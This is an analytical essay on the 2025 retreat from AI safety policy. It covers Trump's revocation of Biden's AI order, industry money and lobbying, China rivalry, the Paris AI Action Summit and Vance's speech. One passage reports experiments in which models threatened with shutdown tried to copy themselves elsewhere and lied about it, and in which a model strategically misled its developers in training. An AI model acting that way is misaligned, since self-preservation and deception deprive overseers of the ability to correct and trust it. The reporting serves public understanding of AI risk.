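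In Order 14179, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder American "AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The review was to begin immediately and had no end date. The same three advisers had 180 days to produce an AI action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

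Trump was somewhat selective in cancelling Biden's AI policies. His list of 20 January revoked the AI order along with dozens of others that had nothing to do with technology, which suggests a partisan motive. But the list left out Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days earlier to speed up the building of AI data centres. Party politics alone would not explain why Trump kept, at least for a while, the order that promoted growth.

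### The reasons the White House gave

Innovation is the reason given most often for the revocation in both Order 14179 and the fact sheet. Trump called Biden's policies "barriers to American AI innovation". In the fact sheet, the White House said that the requirements in Biden's order were "unnecessarily burdensome" and "would stifle" private companies, but it did not name a company or product that they had held back. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Defense One that Biden's order was mostly about gathering information.

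The White House also objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". This is partly an objection of principle, which someone can hold whatever the size of the risk. But it overstates the control in Biden's order, which required only disclosure from developers.

Trump also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This complaint, like the platform's phrase about "Radical Leftwing ideas", applies much more to the civil-rights provisions of Biden's order than to its reporting rules. It resembles the claim that people who warn about AI have bad motives, but here the suspected motive is political control of speech. Neither White House text repeats LeCun and Andreessen's earlier charge of regulatory capture.

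Trump also made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for prosperity, competitiveness and national security. Neither text names China, although dominance implies rivals. Biden had also wanted American leadership in AI, so the disagreement was over whether his rules helped or hindered it. National security is an awkward reason for ending the reports, since weapons and cyber-attacks were among their main subjects.

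The fact sheet gives another reason near the top, that Trump was "fulfilling his promise". It ends with "free speech and human flourishing", almost exactly the platform's wording.

The White House did not claim in either text that anyone had exaggerated catastrophic AI risk, though either would have been an obvious place to do so. It also did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or safety tests. The closest it came was the word "unnecessary". A reporting rule might be unnecessary because the danger is small, because companies run the tests anyway, or because reports to Washington don't make anybody safer. The White House did not say which it meant.

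### What ended and what survived

The revocation changed less than either side suggested. Biden's order had mostly given agencies tasks with deadlines, and by January 2025 they had essentially finished them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The Council therefore concluded that the repeal in itself had "little substantive impact".

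The important exception was developers' continuing duty to report on their most powerful models, which lapsed with the order. A trade association source had told Defense One in July 2024 that apart from these reports the effect of repeal would "likely be inconsequential". The revocation had the most effect on the part of the order most relevant to catastrophic risk, but this was because that part was ongoing. The White House never singled it out as a target. Kaushik warned that without the information in such reports the government would struggle to design good rules later.

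Much of what agencies had already produced stayed in force for the time being:

- Final rules, such as one applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, could only go through a new round of formal rulemaking.
- The budget office's memoranda on using and buying AI stood until the office revised them. The first included the safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.
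- Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security also stood, pending review. It pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, including through pilot projects with frontier models, so the Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump might keep much of it.
- The US AI Safety Institute continued to exist, and Trump did not mention it in either order.

Supporters of Biden's order worried most about what would happen to the memoranda. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had told Defense One that without the order agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their systems worked or were just making decisions based on race or sex. The future of the memoranda was still undecided in January 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected the revised versions to show how much the government's own use of AI would change.

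The institute's survival is harder to reconcile with a belief that the danger was imaginary. A president who thought testing frontier models was pointless could have told the Commerce Department to close it that week. But Trump may not have gotten to it in his administration's busy first four days.

Party politics is the best-supported explanation for the revocation. Trump promised it within five weeks of Biden's signature, for a reason that barely applied to the order, and kept to the promise while he and his party added new reasons. The wish for growth may have been a second motive, and would help to explain why he did not revoke the data-centre order, but he and his party cited it publicly only after he had made the promise. Nothing in the promise, the platform or the two orders suggests that he needed to believe the warnings were exaggerated. Some of the people who advised and funded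 him did believe this, but their influence is a separate question.

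## Industry money, rivalry with China and public opinion

In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. The best-known technology investors endorsed him seven months later, so their money cannot have bought the original promise. It could still have helped him win, discouraged him from dropping the promise, or influenced his AI policy in office.

### Donors and appointments

Technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaigns, according to a Guardian analysis of official filings cited in Kabir's *How much did Silicon Valley billionaires donate to Trump and Harris?* Nearly $250 million came from Elon Musk, who backed Trump, and about $120 million went to Harris. That leaves roughly $30 million given to Trump by the other technology billionaires, about a quarter of what they gave Harris.

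Musk gave mainly through his America PAC, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. He was its only donor, and it spent about $72 million on Trump's behalf between July and September, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far* (2024). But Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and that same summer he cautiously supported California's SB 1047. It therefore seems unlikely that he backed Trump mainly to end safety rules he thought needless.

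Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fit that description better, though they gave far less. Each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Michigan Public. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reports that Andreessen objected to Biden's AI order and said he could not tolerate the idea of "linear algebra being declared a state secret". The order did not classify any mathematics, but Andreessen feared that the government would later do so.

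AI was only one of Andreessen and Horowitz's three main complaints about Biden, alongside taxes and cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2024). Cryptocurrency may have mattered more to them, judging by their firm's political donations. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had given nearly $50 million to political committees since December 2023, mostly to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In October 2024, Horowitz announced that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Harris, whom they had known for years (Fortune, 2024).

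Fortune (2024) reported that David Sacks, another venture capitalist, hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million for Trump. In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. Both appointments came a year after Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. They mattered more for later policy, because Order 14179 made Sacks one of the three advisers in charge of reviewing Biden's remaining measures.

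### What the lobbying figures show

Lobbying on AI grew greatly during these years. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted the federal lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in a year.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
| --- | --- | --- |
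| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number rose by 66% in 2023, when Biden signed his order, by 40% in 2024, and by 15% in 2025, when Trump replaced the order. These figures don't suggest that a sudden burst of lobbying reversed policy in January 2025, though lobbying can take time to work.

AI lobbying figures cover much more than opposition to safety rules. Health companies, banks and arms manufacturers lobby on AI too. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Andreessen Horowitz did, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year. The estimate leaves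 out companies' in-house lobbyists and includes some fees for other issues, so actual spending on AI lobbying could be higher or lower.

Companies have far more lobbyists than their critics do. Tanglis and O'Grady found that businesses and their trade associations accounted for 82% of lobbying assignments on AI in 2025, counting a lobbyist once for each client. *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout, found that groups concerned with AI governance typically spent in the low six figures or less, while large defence and technology firms spent millions.

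Frontier AI developers came late to lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a record for the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the third quarter Anthropic had reached $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to the filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures total $5.79 million, while POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives about $7.5 million for the same three companies. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Higher total spending doesn't necessarily mean more pressure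 against safety, because Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI throughout, wants stricter rules than most of the industry.

The best evidence that lobbying changed anything comes from before the 2024 election. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign with stalling bills to regulate AI. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their success, and Congress rarely passes major technology laws anyway. But if the lobbying was even partly responsible, it made Trump's task easier without having to change his mind, because it left him no law to repeal.

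### The super PACs of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it believed were holding the industry back, and that it would align with Sacks's views on regulation. NOTUS reports that the network's main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025. Almost all of it came from Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each.

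By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's filings showed $75.5 million through March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The larger figure includes affiliated groups, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes it as committed money.

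Public First, a rival network supporting candidates who wanted stricter regulation, formed a few months after Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.

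The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law. It then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so it means little that at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million overall, according to NDTV Profit's figures, less than the $63 million Public First says it spent. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

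Industry money did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

These super PACs can't have caused the decisions Trump, France and Britain made in early 2025, because the PACs did not exist yet. They are better evidence of what some investors wanted to protect afterwards, and of how divided the industry was about it.

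### Belief and investment

Andreessen published his case against the warnings about AI in June 2023, and he also invests in companies that safety rules could burden. His beliefs and his financial interest both lead to the same essays, donations and advice, so his conduct doesn't show which one motivated him. Someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to invest in it, and investing gives him a reason to keep thinking so. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups, which the two investors could have sincerely believed while also having money in start-ups.

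Cases where a person's beliefs and interests conflict are more informative. Andrew Ng sits on the board of Amazon, which spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI. But he dismissed the risk of extinction in May 2023, almost a year before he joined the board, so the seat does not explain his view, although he already ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

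OpenAI's employees may be a clearer case. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after they strongly objected. Many employees hold shares in OpenAI and would presumably profit from lighter rules. They may have disliked the politics of the gift more than its effect on safety, but financial interest alone would not have led them to object.

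Money would have played a role even if Andreessen and Horowitz were completely sincere. They had dinner with Trump, an opportunity few professors with the same doubts would have had. If their argument persuaded him that the warnings were overblown, their wealth still helped them get a hearing. In that case, industry money and the claim that the warnings were overstated would be parts of a single cause.

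### DeepSeek, Stargate and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It came close to the best American models on several tests, and anyone could download it. Yet DeepSeek said that training R1's base model had cost only a few million dollars.

Financial markets took a week to react to R1. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips. Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked Americans who had assumed they were ahead. Kraus attributes the line to an influential Trump donor. Trump had signed both of his January orders on AI before Nvidia's shares fell.

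The Stargate announcement also came before the alarm. On 21 January Trump stood with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they promised to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centres. The companies and their backers, not the government, were to pay for it. Work on the first site, in Texas, had begun while Biden's order was in force, so it is hard to argue that the order was stopping such projects.

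R1 may still have influenced decisions made after January, including what JD Vance said in Paris and Britain's renaming of its institute. It cannot explain the title of the French summit, which was chosen months before R1's release.

Rivalry with China long predated R1. In July 2024 Fortune reported Andreessen's view that Trump understood the need to win the AI race and would not hold back American companies. This rivalry is a more plausible driver of the policy shift than R1, but it was not the reason Trump first gave. Biden also competed with China, restricting its access to advanced chips, but he kept his safety rules. Trump's administration later approved the sale of some advanced chips to China, an odd choice if beating China was the overriding aim.

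Fear of a rival does not by itself determine safety policy. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress created NASA and funded science teaching. Comparing the AI rivalry with China to Sputnik supports public investment much more directly than it supports ending reports on biological weapons.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI poses real national security problems but argues that they call for stronger rules. He also says that many policymakers have believed in Regulation Sacrifice since 2022. If so, the belief was already common when governments built the safety agenda of 2023, and something else must have changed by 2025 for it to prevail.

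The race argument would be stronger if safety rules had substantially slowed American companies, but the White House had given no example.

### What voters wanted

Most people in the United States and Britain did not want less caution on AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough; 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

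In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. Of these, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier.

None of these questions was about whether warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Gallup combined safety with data security, which many people may care about more, and respondents to all three surveys could have been thinking of scams, privacy or their jobs. The results therefore show that voters wanted rules, but not that they shared Yoshua Bengio's fears.

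By contrast, Kraus mentions Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and by four in the United States. But someone can like ChatGPT and still want the government to test it, and a four-point rise is rather small to explain a reversal of American policy.

It probably mattered more that few people based their vote on AI in 2024, when even the Republican platform barely mentioned it. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that isn't paying much attention, so public opinion may have allowed the shift without causing it.

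This changed as data centres spread. In 2025 half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Bloomberg Government. By March 2026 about a third thought data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll that November said AI would do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The exit poll covered only people who voted, in an election that Democrats won decisively, so it may not reflect the views of the whole country. Much of the anger was about electricity bills and jobs, but a series of AI-enabled cyber-attacks also added to the worry.

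### Kraus's four causes

A G7 statement on AI in June 2025 that did not contain the word "safety" prompted Kraus to write his account of the shift that August. He puts Trump's influence first among his four causes, but his evidence for them is uneven.

As evidence of commercial success, Kraus cites OpenAI's claim of more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, reports that Anthropic was earning over $333 million a month, and American defence contracts worth up to $200 million per company. These figures date from mid-2025, months after the decisions they are supposed to help explain. ChatGPT became popular before those decisions, but also before the safety agenda, and Kraus writes that the pace of progress frightened people. Success could have made governments more eager for AI or more worried about it. It supports the overstatement claim only weakly, in that the benefits had arrived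 and a catastrophe had not.

Kraus points out that American searches for "AI race" rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that in autumn 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that surpasses humans. The commission's advice is good evidence that the race argument had reached Washington before R1, but the searches rose at about the same time as interest in safety. He also cites an estimate that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15%. Such a gap gives the United States less reason to fear falling behind than it gives smaller democracies.

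Kraus's evidence of industry pressure is strongest for France, where a former minister was among Mistral AI's founders. Elsewhere he says only that lobbying has "likely played a role". He also mentions Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who signed one of the main US state AI laws in 2024 and by 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such laws. Polis's support shows that the shift was not confined to Republicans, but Kraus does not establish whether lobbying, concern for growth or something else changed the governor's position.

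The evidence is strongest for Trump's influence, at least within the United States. Biden's government had introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and held talks with Chinese officials in Geneva, but such efforts lost priority once he left office. Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and his administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. Other governments had good reason to avoid a quarrel with him over AI, but Kraus does not identify any that changed its policy for this reason.

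## How France changed the subject of the summit

France began to turn away from the safety agenda in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit and a year before Trump's re-election. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, a law that regulates AI according to the risk of each use. The European Parliament also wanted binding rules for general-purpose models, regardless of their use. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, objected to those rules.

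### The three-country paper

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a paper by Italy, France and Germany, argues that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". On that principle, the law would cover the application ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for model developers. Each developer would have to publish a "model card" describing a model's capabilities, limits and intended use, along with the results of bias studies and red-team tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, and the EU would consider adding some only if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", which would have put stricter rules on the most powerful models.

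All three had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the models themselves had the potential for catastrophic harm. Their stated worry in the paper was that administrative burdens would hold back European companies. They did not retract the declaration's claim or call it exaggerated.

This was a new position for France. Kraus points out that 18 months earlier the French government had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and France had gained a promising AI company of its own, Mistral AI, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Mistral co-founder Cédric O (O is his surname) had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022 and was a founding member of Macron's party. He warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much.

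Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that O was leading Mistral's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told O on X that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". Germany also had a national favourite, Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2023) said that the three governments had acted under pressure from the two companies.

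The evidence for Mistral's influence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The company had access to Macron's circle, and France changed its position soon after it had a company with something to lose. But Macron had supported start-ups since 2017 and may not have needed much persuading. Neither company was Italian, so their lobbying explains Italy's position less well.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected the proposal, saying, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks". The final AI Act included binding duties for general-purpose models, so France lost much of this argument, but it had more control over the summit.

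### The new name

Macron decided to host a summit soon after the Bletchley summit. In spring 2024, he asked Anne Bouverot to organise what Modern Ghana still called an AI "safety summit". Bouverot had a doctorate in AI, had run the mobile phone industry's global trade association, and was co-chairing a commission on French AI strategy. By the Seoul summit that May, governments were calling the event the AI Action Summit.

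Bouverot explained the change on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast on 19 July 2024. She said that safety tends to focus on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits people needed to see that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Her first reason was that warnings about risk made people hesitate to use AI, and neither reason implies that those warnings were false. Bouverot added that she did not know who would win the American election, so she was not adapting to a Trump victory.

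She wanted no new voluntary commitments from companies, but did want to take stock of the existing ones and turn them into technical standards. She doubted that a summit about red-teaming and frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about cancer detection, education and the climate.

That same day a faulty software update was disrupting computers around the world, and the host asked Bouverot whether such failures put more pressure on her. She answered that chatbots were not "critical systems". Losing access to one was annoying but would not delay a flight, and special checks were needed when an airline used AI. This is the same principle as in the three-country paper. It suits ordinary failures better than weapons, as does Newsom's similar objection to SB 1047.

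The word "action" could have included work on safety, since the risk thresholds and company safety frameworks planned in Seoul were due by the French summit. In November 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) thanked Macron and Bouverot for clearly putting the emphasis on action.

### Where the organisers put safety

The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was in Paris part of the track on trust, along with cyber security, disinformation, ethics and discrimination. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said this track would also deal with "serious risks" from malicious use of AI.

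Loss of human control was not on the agenda. Bouverot gave the reason in an interview shortly before the summit: "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said that the Bletchley summit took place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new, and that the global conversation had since moved on.

Her claim was too strong even then. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had reported an experiment in which leading models faced a threat of being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied about it when researchers asked. The same month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. The copying attempts failed, and the researchers had invented the scenario, so Bouverot could fairly have said that no system was close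 to escaping. But the experiments gave some evidence about how more capable systems might behave.

She also said she wanted to work from "whatever level of consensus" scientists had reached. This cautious-sounding standard excludes any danger that experts disagree about, and they disagreed widely about loss of control.

"Not science fiction" became something of a slogan for the summit. In the press kit, Bouverot promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". On 5 February 2025 she told a French parliamentary committee that the more people try AI, the more they see that it is a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, not science fiction (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. RUSI's *What Comes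 After the Paris AI Summit?* also reported that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

Macron was more careful, and in his introduction to the press kit he wrote of "risks and legitimate concerns" about the reliability of information, the protection of rights and access to AI for everyone. He listed trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", among the summit's priorities, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. He called the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence". On 11 February he told the summit "We do not want any subjugation" and called for open access to AI for the entire planet, according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). He expressed a fear that France and other countries would depend on AI they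 did not control.

### The statement

At Bletchley, governments had warned of "catastrophic" harm. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) did not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the two earlier summits, and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". They did not mention the thresholds ministers had planned in Seoul.

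Most of the statement is about other things. Its six priorities include reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting workers and making AI sustainable. Nine countries, among them France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform for public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The United States and Britain did not sign, for different reasons.

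Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans reportedly disliked the text's stress on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These complaints resemble Trump's objections to Biden's AI order and have nothing to do with exaggerated forecasts. The text expressed no alarm about catastrophe, so such alarm could hardly have been why the Americans refused to sign.

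Washington may have helped to keep existential risk out of the summit statement. According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that Washington had demanded a statement without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but includes a good deal on the other two, so France may have given way on the point it cared about least.

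More likely, France never intended to include existential risk. The agenda already omitted loss of control, and RUSI described a leaked draft as making "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims". The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all the EU's member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. That doesn't rule out earlier American pressure, because Trump had been in office for more than two weeks by then. But Bouverot told deputies that the organisers had chosen the panel titles well over two weeks before she spoke, and not for political reasons. She was answering a deputy who had noticed that the French programme's phrase "efficient" AI sounded like Trump's new department of government efficiency.

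### The money

The clearest result of the summit was a set of investment pledges. CSIS reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, presented a European total of €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission would add €50 billion. These were promises, and companies often include projects they had already planned in such totals.

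Bouverot had told deputies that the summit had "a clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. In his speech on 10 February, Macron advertised France's nuclear power to companies that needed electricity for data centres. He replied to Trump's slogan about oil, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug". A business day took place at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, complained beforehand that the French seemed to be turning the summit into "a French industry fair".

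The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* put the new public interest AI partnership at $400 million, well under 1% of the investment France announced. A week earlier, the chairman of the parliamentary committee had mentioned a plan for €2.5 billion over five years.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summit should have been a natural place to discuss the first International AI Safety Report, which governments had supported at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts published it in January 2025, with the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report was meant to establish where scientists agreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and Bouverot said she wanted to work from that agreement.

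The organisers gave it little attention. RUSI reports that it was discussed in a "back room", and Caroli reports that Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events. The final statement does not mention it, although the signatories reaffirmed plans for a separate UN scientific panel on AI. Bengio said that recent papers showed AI systems developing self-preservation goals, and that people could no longer dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

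Caroli writes that many of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had produced them by the time of the summit, but that none of them presented its framework there. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

### Critics and defenders

Tegmark compared Paris to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and journalists refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. The Guardian's *'Engine of inequality'* quotes him as saying that "asteroid denial is back in full swing". His institute, which had thanked the hosts three months earlier, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

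Tegmark's comparison holds only if the danger is obvious, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was. The critics had a stronger argument when they pointed to unfinished work, because even a host who doubted the worst forecasts could have followed up on the thresholds and the scientific report.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, the Oxford scholars who also criticised Vance's speech in Paris, welcomed the move away from a narrow focus on safety. So did others who had long studied AI's present harms. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who had been at Bletchley, said the attention to existential risk there "was really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it had drowned out other concerns and given policymakers little they could act on.

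The organisers also had a good case for inviting more countries. They pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. A government in Africa or Latin America may reasonably care more about access to computing power than about dangers from models it has no part in building. This argument does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Bengio said he embraced the aim of spreading AI's benefits "completely", but thought governments should also take precautions against loss of control.

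The summit paid less attention to AI's present harms than its defenders might have hoped. RUSI found discussion of them "notably muted". Caroli noted that Macron's description of the European model of AI covered intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children but left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. Discrimination and surveillance would have been more prominent in Paris if the aim had been to replace distant dangers with present ones.

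### What moved the French government

The wish to build up French industry best explains why France changed the subject. That wish was already behind the November 2023 paper, Bouverot stated it openly to parliament, and it produced the summit's largest result. French officials also seem to have sincerely considered catastrophic risk less urgent than jobs, energy and access to AI, and this priority suited French companies. Bouverot thought the forecast of loss of control was unfounded, at least for the time being, and without that belief the organisers might have given the subject a session. But she said so publicly only in February 2025, long after France had changed the summit's name. The government also did not treat every warning as false, since it kept malicious use on the agenda and had joined the international network of AI safety institutes in autumn 2024. The claim that the risks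 were overstated therefore helps explain what France left out of the programme, but France had sufficient reason to change the subject without it.

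## What Vance argued in Paris

On 11 February 2025, the summit's second day, JD Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president. He spoke for about fifteen minutes. Near the start, he set AI safety aside as the theme of an earlier summit and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

He then made four points: the United States would keep its lead in AI, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free from ideological bias, and AI would create jobs.

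### American leadership and the cost of rules

Vance wanted American AI to remain the "gold standard" and the United States to be the partner other countries choose. He expected the country to attract over half of the roughly $700 billion that forecasters thought the world would spend on AI in 2028. He credited the American lead to an "open regulatory environment". But Biden's executive order had been in force for almost fifteen of the previous sixteen months, so if openness explains the lead, Biden's rules cannot have restricted AI development much.

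He also warned other countries against technology from authoritarian governments, which he said would "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". He mentioned cheap CCTV and 5G equipment but never named China. He added that a deal might be too good to be true, and that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". He may have been thinking of DeepSeek's R1, which had been released as a free download three weeks earlier.

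Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, the first steel that factories could make cheaply in bulk. He said this new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks, but he did not name an AI product that any rule had stopped. Steam is also an awkward precedent for his argument, because Congress began regulating steamboat boilers in 1838, after a series of deadly explosions, and steam power kept spreading.

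The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, made a fuller case for this part of the speech. It argued that layers of cautious digital rules had left Europe with few leading technology companies, and that if Western governments hobble their own companies, autocracies will supply the world instead. This is a serious argument about growth and influence, but it is weaker against rules on catastrophic risk. The European rules the institute blames mostly regulate other things, and a country could loosen them while still testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

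### Bias and jobs

Vance illustrated ideological bias with image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He concluded that American AI must never restrict free speech, and that people can be trusted to "develop their own ideas". He did not say who would decide whether a system was biased. If a government decided, it would be judging speech, which is what he objected to.

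Vance's most confident forecast in the speech was about jobs. He said AI "will never replace human beings", and argued that almost all of its most immediate uses, in fields from law to manufacturing, supplement workers. That may have been a fair description of early 2025, but it doesn't show that AI will never replace them.

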